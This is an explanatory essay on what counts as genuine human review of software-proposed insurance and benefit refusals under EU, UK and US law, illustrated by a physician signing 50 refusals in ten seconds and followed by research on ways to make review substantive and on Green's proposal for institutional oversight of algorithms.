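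An example helps compare the legal standards for human review. A physician at a health insurer signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, a fifth of a second each, without opening a file. Software proposed every refusal, and the physician has the authority to change any of them. A former Cigna doctor described working at this speed with PxDx, the company's claim review system.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

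Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit or a medical claim would normally have such an effect. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For decisions based on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

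EU law therefore doesn't require a human reviewer for every claim. A welfare agency can decide claims without one if a statute with suitable safeguards allows it. But an insurer with no exception to rely on needs a reviewer, and what the reviewer does affects whether the law counts it as human review.

The EU's data protection authorities addressed what counts as human review in joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed a line in the draft that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles do not count as human involvement. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a reviewer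 needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything added by the person affected.

The physician in the example has the authority and presumably the competence, but assessed nothing. A caseworker who spends two minutes on a risk profile without looking at the records behind it is harder to classify. Privacy International asked the regulators to distinguish more clearly between a person who decides on a loan from an automated profile and an algorithm that decides without meaningful human input. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many risks of discrimination are similar in both cases, because people may follow a computer's recommendation blindly.

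### When the score is already the decision

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, took a different approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

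The German court that referred the case pointed out that, if SCHUFA was right, nobody had to give the loan applicant a full explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not provide one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff took part in the decision but nearly always followed the score. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency.

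By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells fraud scores to insurers could be making the decision if insurers refuse nearly every claim with a high score. Override rates as low as those in the Polish employment offices would then be legal evidence. The judges did not say what percentage counts as "almost all". It is less clear whether their reasoning covers a score an agency produces for its own staff.

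A court that looks only at how often reviewers follow the software may treat careful reviewers the same as those who read nothing. Suppose software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers who read every file and correct all 20 errors still follow the software in 98% of cases, while reviewers who read nothing follow it in 100%.

### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the work of Uber's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had detected. The company said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown the team's role to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision, and Uber had not adequately explained the reviewers' qualifications.

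In a related case, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers.

Neither ruling concerned benefits or insurance, but the Uber case shows that a company can have to prove its human review was real. The drivers could not have known what happened inside the team. The court expected Uber to provide the evidence and counted its absence against the company. Under the GDPR, organisations must generally be able to show that they comply.

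### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

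These duties mostly concern whether a person *could* intervene. A provider that supplies clear instructions and a working override button may satisfy Article 14 even if a physician never presses it. The fault would then lie with the insurer, for example if its quotas left the physician no time to read. Lawmakers demanded more for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

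The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk.

| Use | Covered by the high-risk duties? |
|---|---|
| A public authority's AI for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Yes |
| AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes |
| AI with which a private insurer refuses claims | Not listed |
| Software that follows only rules written by people | Generally not "AI" under the Act |

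An insurer's AI for setting someone's premium is therefore high-risk, but its AI for deciding whether to pay for their operation appears not to be. The second system could be high-risk if the insurer provides public health cover on behalf of the state. The last row probably excludes systems like Robodebt's income averaging and the Polish profiling tool, because they followed fixed formulas.

The EU AI Act's duties for benefits and insurance pricing were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, EU claimants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

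### The UK's definition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

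The definition puts the regulators' earlier warning about rubber-stamping into statute. But the same Act made it easier for organisations to take significant decisions by software alone, which they may generally do if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. So a benefits claimant whose case involves no sensitive data may be refused by software and then have to ask for a human reviewer.

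### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a patient's protection depends on the type of insurance. KFF explains that, under federal rules from 2023 and guidance from 2024, Medicare Advantage plans cannot decide medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds that the software must consider the recommendations of the patient's own doctor. The government declined to add further AI safeguards in its Medicare Advantage rule for 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

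Medicaid's rules for private plans require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make each refusal but do not mention AI. ERISA requires employer plans to give every claim a "full and fair" review, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what this means when software is involved. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, which are generally exempt from state insurance laws.

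### State laws and what they ask of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is among the more demanding laws on human review. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes.

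More than a dozen states now have laws on AI in insurers' coverage decisions. They share the principle that software should not refuse care on its own, but differ on what the human reviewer must do. Some newer laws cover "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

| State | What the reviewer must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Evaluate the patient's history, circumstances and doctor's recommendations | June 2026 |
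| Iowa | Make the final decision, with AI not its sole basis | July 2026 |
| Indiana (downcoding) | Review the medical record | July 2026 |
| Georgia | Review and approve each refusal | January 2027 |
| Utah | Use independent medical judgement | January 2027 |
| Illinois (downcoding) | Check the claim against current coding guidelines | January 2028 |

PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports the Washington duty. Lawyers disagree about who can carry out the review in Indiana. Silverboard and colleagues describe review by a health professional, while Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* refers to any human employee or contractor. Someone without clinical training could open the record, as the law requires, and still miss a mistake.

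A few states also make insurers report data on denials. Washington requires the number of prior authorization requests denied with the help of AI. Maryland requires quarterly figures on denials, including whether software played a part, and its commissioner can investigate a significant increase. These figures can help regulators decide what to investigate, but they don't show whether anyone read the files.

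### Federal efforts to limit state laws

In December 2025 President Trump directed the attorney general by executive order to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

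States may weaken or drop their rules anyway. The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that the executive order could weaken enforcement and push states towards rules that insurers can evade more easily. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. That year, however, it also passed a separate law requiring a qualified professional to review refusals based on medical necessity.

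The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers but would keep state rules for those who deploy and use AI. An insurer that buys software is a user, so state laws requiring it to review refusals would probably survive. An insurer that builds its own model might argue that it is a developer.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

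The table shows how these tests apply to the physician who signed without opening a file, assuming each law is in force and covers the patient's plan.

| Rule | Does the physician's review break it? | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | A data protection authority or the patient, with the insurer having to justify its review |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because private claims refusals are not listed | No one, if the Act does not apply |
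| UK Act of 2025 | The refusals count as solely automated, so safeguards and the limits on health data apply | The Information Commissioner or the patient |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes | CMS, by auditing the plan |
| California and Washington | Yes | State regulators with access to the insurer's records |
| Utah | Yes, if the physician simply adopted the software's view | The state insurance department, with more difficulty |
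| Georgia | Probably, since the physician approved but did not review | The state insurance department |
| Iowa | Arguable | The state insurance department |
| ERISA | Unsettled, though the plan's own terms may forbid it | The Department of Labor or plan members |

The result under Iowa's law is arguable because "sole basis" can be read in two ways. The insurer could say that the refusal rested on both the software's output and a physician's approval. A patient could answer that the physician had looked at nothing, so the only reason for the refusal came from the software. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, but a legislature can reduce the ambiguity by naming the evidence a reviewer must consider.

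The best evidence of compliance with most of these rules would be a log showing which files the physician opened and when. The insurer holds that log, while the patient sees only a letter with a signature or a statement that a physician made the decision. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can inspect at any time how reviewers use automated systems. At least 25 states have issued guidance, based on a model bulletin, under which regulators can ask insurers how they use AI systems and what the results are. These powers help only if an official has a reason to use them and knows to ask for the log.

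Patients can sometimes get the records through a lawsuit. In the case against UnitedHealth, the judge let the plaintiffs sue without first completing Medicare's appeals, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But discovery takes years and suits a large group of patients better than one person with a $350 bill.

The example is also unusually easy to judge. If the physician had opened each record for 20 seconds, the log would show access to every file but not whether the physician had considered the contents. None of these laws sets a minimum review time. A regulator would have to ask the physician to explain particular refusals or have another clinician recheck them.

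### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green doubts that better wording would solve the problem. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, consisting of 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two kinds of US risk-assessment tool. He sorted them by what they required people to do.

| Approach | Documents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
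| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they should not |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The documents do not define it, and its usual elements do not reliably help |

The right to request human review after a decision is common in the first group, but people who have already been harmed need the knowledge and means to use it. Green found three recurring elements in the third group: reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. He argues that many officials already have the power to disagree but use it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and in one study transparency made people worse at spotting a model's errors. Automation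 bias has also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the algorithm's output.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to address those doubts. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and judges have no reason to use one that may only support sentences they would have chosen anyway.

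He makes a similar point about guidance that treats a decision as automated when reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. He argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides is a bad one, so the agency should improve it or stop using it. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that a claims office is doing well either.

The survey is limited because all ten documents about risk-assessment tools fall into the discretion group, and several come from the tools' developers or the agencies using them. They show more about how organisations defend a tool than about how legislators regulate one. Later evidence on people's abilities is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The bail judges' overrides support that conclusion, but the Colorado child protection trial gives it little support.

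### Blame for the nearest person

Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame downwards, citing the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers, rather than the driver, by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention centred on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automated systems had limited what they could understand or control.

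Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The physician with 50 refusals could end up in the same position. Their signature is on every letter, while the people who chose the software and set the pace remain out of sight. A physician who signs without reading still bears some blame, and has more power to object than a clerk. In the best-documented claims cases, blame has gone higher. Patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth as companies, and the Robodebt investigators named senior officials. But that took lawsuits and a royal commission, and an ordinary complaint about one refusal may get no further than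 the person who signed the refusal.

### In defence of a duty to review

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in an automated process can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity, or slowing a decision down. They want lawmakers to specify the human's purpose and to regulate the person and the machine together. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whom Green cites, argues that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision depends on context and ethics. Neither argument supports the physician's review in the example, because the physician gave no reasons and exercised no judgement.

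A duty to review also gives patients something to enforce. The Cigna plaintiffs could sue over the lack of review without proving that each refusal was medically wrong. Without such a duty, an insurer could remove the physician from the process, and patients would have fewer grounds for complaint.

Review can protect patients simply by being expensive, as it did when Cigna found it cheaper to pay for a small test than to refuse it. If regulators enforced a duty to read each file, refusing cheap tests in bulk would again cost insurers more than it saved, even if the physicians never caught an error. Insurers would also pay for more unnecessary tests, and members would bear some of that cost through their premiums.

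This defence works only if someone checks that the reading takes place. Green would require public agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

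## Attempts to make review substantive

Green wants agencies to show that their review works, but they first need a way of organising review that does. Researchers have tested some proposed methods in experiments, mostly with people who do not decide claims. Other proposals are still only recommendations.

Getting reviewers to disagree with automated advice more often does not necessarily improve decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on AI advice, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all the advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

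### Judging the case before seeing the output

A reviewer who opens a file and sees "refuse" may start from that answer and only adjust it, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to hide the system's output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists.

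Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make their own judgment before or after seeing an AI's. Participants read witness statements that pointed to a defendant's guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI system gave the wrong assessment in a third of cases. In the first experiment, 74 people judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment and 76 judged it afterwards. The table shows how many were right when the AI was wrong.

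| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's assessment off screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first helped only until the AI's assessment appeared. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the assessment and 32 were right afterwards, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer testimony gave much the same result. In that experiment, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

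Other experiments have been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it were more accurate and followed it less often. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people reflective questions about the AI's suggestions made them more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, a task closer to a medical director's work than choosing food. Three methods meant to force people to think before accepting the AI's recommendations failed to reduce bias from them.

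Recording a reviewer's first judgement can show whether the software changed their mind, even if it doesn't improve decisions. If a reviewer and the software agree, nobody can tell from the final decision alone whether the reviewer relied on the software or reached the same view independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's final answers with the answers they gave before seeing any advice. A claims office that kept both answers could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the software's advice.

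The main drawback of substantive review is that someone has to read every file properly. The forcing functions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers under pressure may type "refuse" every time to unlock the next screen. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found that forcing functions worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many.

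Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide each case first and the software then point out possible mistakes. An outside auditor or a committee would settle any disagreement. They have not tested this arrangement. If the software disagreed with one decision in ten, a reviewer with 60 cases a day would send six to the auditor or committee, who would need enough time to read them.

### Giving reasons for agreeing

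The Polish clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, so agreement was the easier choice. Requiring a written reason for both decisions would remove this imbalance and give claimants something specific to challenge on appeal.

The experimental support is indirect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which people relied less on AI after they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. This is harder than explaining why the suggestion is right, because a reviewer can copy the software's own explanation into the reasons field.

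If the system accepts a stock phrase such as "documents reviewed, criteria not met" as a reason for refusal, staff will soon paste it into every refusal. An office could instead require reviewers to name the document that settled the case and the strongest evidence on the other side. Staff could still fill this in without thinking, but an auditor could open the document and check the answer against it. Writing reasons for 60 refusals a day at two minutes each would take two hours, leaving less time for reading unless the office also reduced the caseload.

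### Minimum times and smaller caseloads

A minimum review time would prevent a reviewer from signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. But a timer records only how long a file is open, so a reviewer can leave it open and answer emails until the time is up. The minimum may also become the normal time, even for a case that needs an hour.

A limit on caseloads gives staff less reason to rush. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff numbers and review time rise with the number of automated decisions, and that agencies don't reward speed. They also advise managers to investigate any sudden drop in overrides. Their advice is based on existing research and the experience of advocates and officials, not on a trial. Cutting a caseworker's daily load from 60 refusals to 18 would require more than three times as many staff.

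A quicker option is to ask reviewers to check less of each case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes per case when they checked only income, compared with about seven and a half for a broader check. The narrower check lets reviewers examine income properly, but it cannot catch a mistake about who lives in the household.

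### Planting known errors

None of these measures shows how many errors reviewers catch. An office could find out by placing wrong refusals in the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test, with planted flaws, for companies that oversee AI agents.

Suppose a claims office plants 100 wrong refusals among the cases sent for review over several months, and reviewers correct 60 of them. The estimated correction rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the reviewers also corrected 90 genuine errors, the queue probably contained about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6), of which about 60 went uncorrected.

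The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A manager who wants a good score could plant refusals with the wrong name at the top, and reviewers would catch them all without reading the medical notes. Reviewers may also learn to recognise test files and warn one another. It would be better to use refusals that independent experts had already found to be wrong, with the identifying details changed. The office would also have to ensure that no real claimant received a planted refusal.

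### A second look at agreed cases

An office can measure errors by having a second person recheck a random sample of the cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the software. The second person should see neither the software's output nor the first decision. If 20 out of 400 refusals in the sample turn out to be wrong, the error rate for such refusals is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. At 25 minutes per file, the recheck would take one person about 22 working days.

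SNAP shows that states can routinely recheck random cases. According to Chohlas-Wood, each state draws a monthly sample of households receiving benefits, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. Because the sample includes only households that receive benefits, the rechecks miss wrongful refusals.

Second reviews can also correct errors before payment, in which case it makes sense to choose cases that are likely to be wrong. Chohlas-Wood used federal records from 2024 to simulate three ways of choosing them. The first ranked cases by a statistical risk score. The second used a hypothetical language model that would read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that didn't match the wages a caseworker had entered. The third combined the two.

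The combined method brought error rates below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that had been at or above that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Flags did worst because a model reading the file cannot detect income that the household never mentioned. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

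Much of that saving follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real and that staff correct 80% of the real ones, so a reviewer would check 12 flags an hour and correct 7.7 errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so the same reviewer would correct only three parts an hour even if every part checked contained an error. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under other assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI can find SNAP errors this reliably.

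The simulation also leaves out some likely problems. It counts the time staff spend on false flags, but not the mistakes they might make by believing them, and it does not measure wrongful denials. Under the combined method, staff who receive a flagged case check only the flags, so they would miss everything else in the file. Chohlas-Wood warns that the extra reviews could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. In another forecast, a state using simpler selection rules estimated that second reviews would cut its payment error rate by about 25%.

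Random rechecks lose their value if the second reviewer can see the first decision and has a reason not to embarrass a colleague. The second reviewer may also apply the same mistaken standard as the first, as apparently happened with van Terheyden's blood test.

### Approving automatically and reading the refusals

Many insurers already let software approve requests but not refuse them. This saves reviewers' time for the decisions that can leave someone without care or income. Suppose software would refuse 1,000 of 10,000 claims. At 25 minutes per file, reading every claim would take about 4,170 hours, but reading only the proposed refusals would take about 417.

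Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that welfare agencies consider a related rule, under which the agency would presume that applicants qualify if decisions are late because staff cannot review cases in time. This recommendation would make the agency, rather than the applicant, bear the consequences of understaffing.

Automatic approval would lead to more wrong approvals. In SNAP, these would raise a state's payment error rate and could leave the state paying at least 5% of benefit costs from October 2027. Households might also have to repay money they had already spent. An agency that wanted to avoid automatic approvals could mark more applications as incomplete, which would stop the deadline from running without an official refusal.

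Allowing only people to refuse claims also does not ensure that anyone reads the claims, as the dispute over Cigna's PxDx shows. Reviews still need planted errors or random rechecks.

### Institutional oversight

Green accepts that better design could improve human review, but doubts that it can solve the problem. He cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about the "ironies of automation", that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better and then ask people to supervise the machine. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Even effective review would not make an unjust system acceptable, and it might make the system harder to oppose.

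Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much human discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests, transparency and the harm an error could do. The claims examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Green.

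| Need for discretion | Algorithm | Who should decide | Claims example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | A well-tested check against an income limit |
| Low | Not trustworthy | Mainly or only people | A wage match that often confuses people with similar names |
| High | Trustworthy | Mainly or only people | A well-tested forecast of recovery time |
| High | Not trustworthy | Only people | An untested score for intent to defraud |

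In the second and third rows, people could use the algorithm only to the extent that research showed it improved their decisions. If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan for monitoring overrides after launch, for example to see whether they differed by race.

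The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the notice-and-comment process they use for new regulations. If the system later caused harm, leaders who had adopted it without evidence could not simply blame the caseworker.

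Green's proposal would have required the Polish labour ministry to have evidence before 2014 that clerks would correct wrong profiles, instead of treating their silence as evidence afterwards. But the procedure depends on agencies reporting honestly. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and they could have misled an approving body too. An agency could also hire a consultant to produce a long document that few people read. The proposal covers government, so a regulator would have to do the approving for private insurers.

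Public approval may be a weak test of whether review works. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looked for illegal rentals. Participants thought better of the decision-maker when a person was involved than when the process was fully automatic. The participants had no evidence that the person caught any errors, so an agency could win approval just by promising a reviewer.

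### Delay, cost and unaided decisions

Testing software with staff before launch takes months, and public approval takes longer. Small agencies may not be able to afford the experiments, although they could share results if they use the same software for similar work. In the meantime, claimants face any errors and backlogs in the existing system.

The existing system may be worse than one that uses an algorithm. Most bail judges did less well than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the Colorado trial suggested that showing workers a risk score can protect children. Delaying a helpful tool also harms people, even if nobody can name them. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. A fair test would therefore compare the proposed system with both current practice and spending the same money on more staff.

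Laboratory tests can also make reviewers look more careful than they will be at work. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 16.7% of participants went along with the AI's wrong assessment. Yet officials in Catalonia reportedly disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk do so. The laboratory and Catalan figures measure different things, since the officials' cases include correct ratings, but an agency that relied on the laboratory result could badly overestimate its staff's independence. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to publish regular reports on how a system performs in use, and to decide each time whether to keep it.
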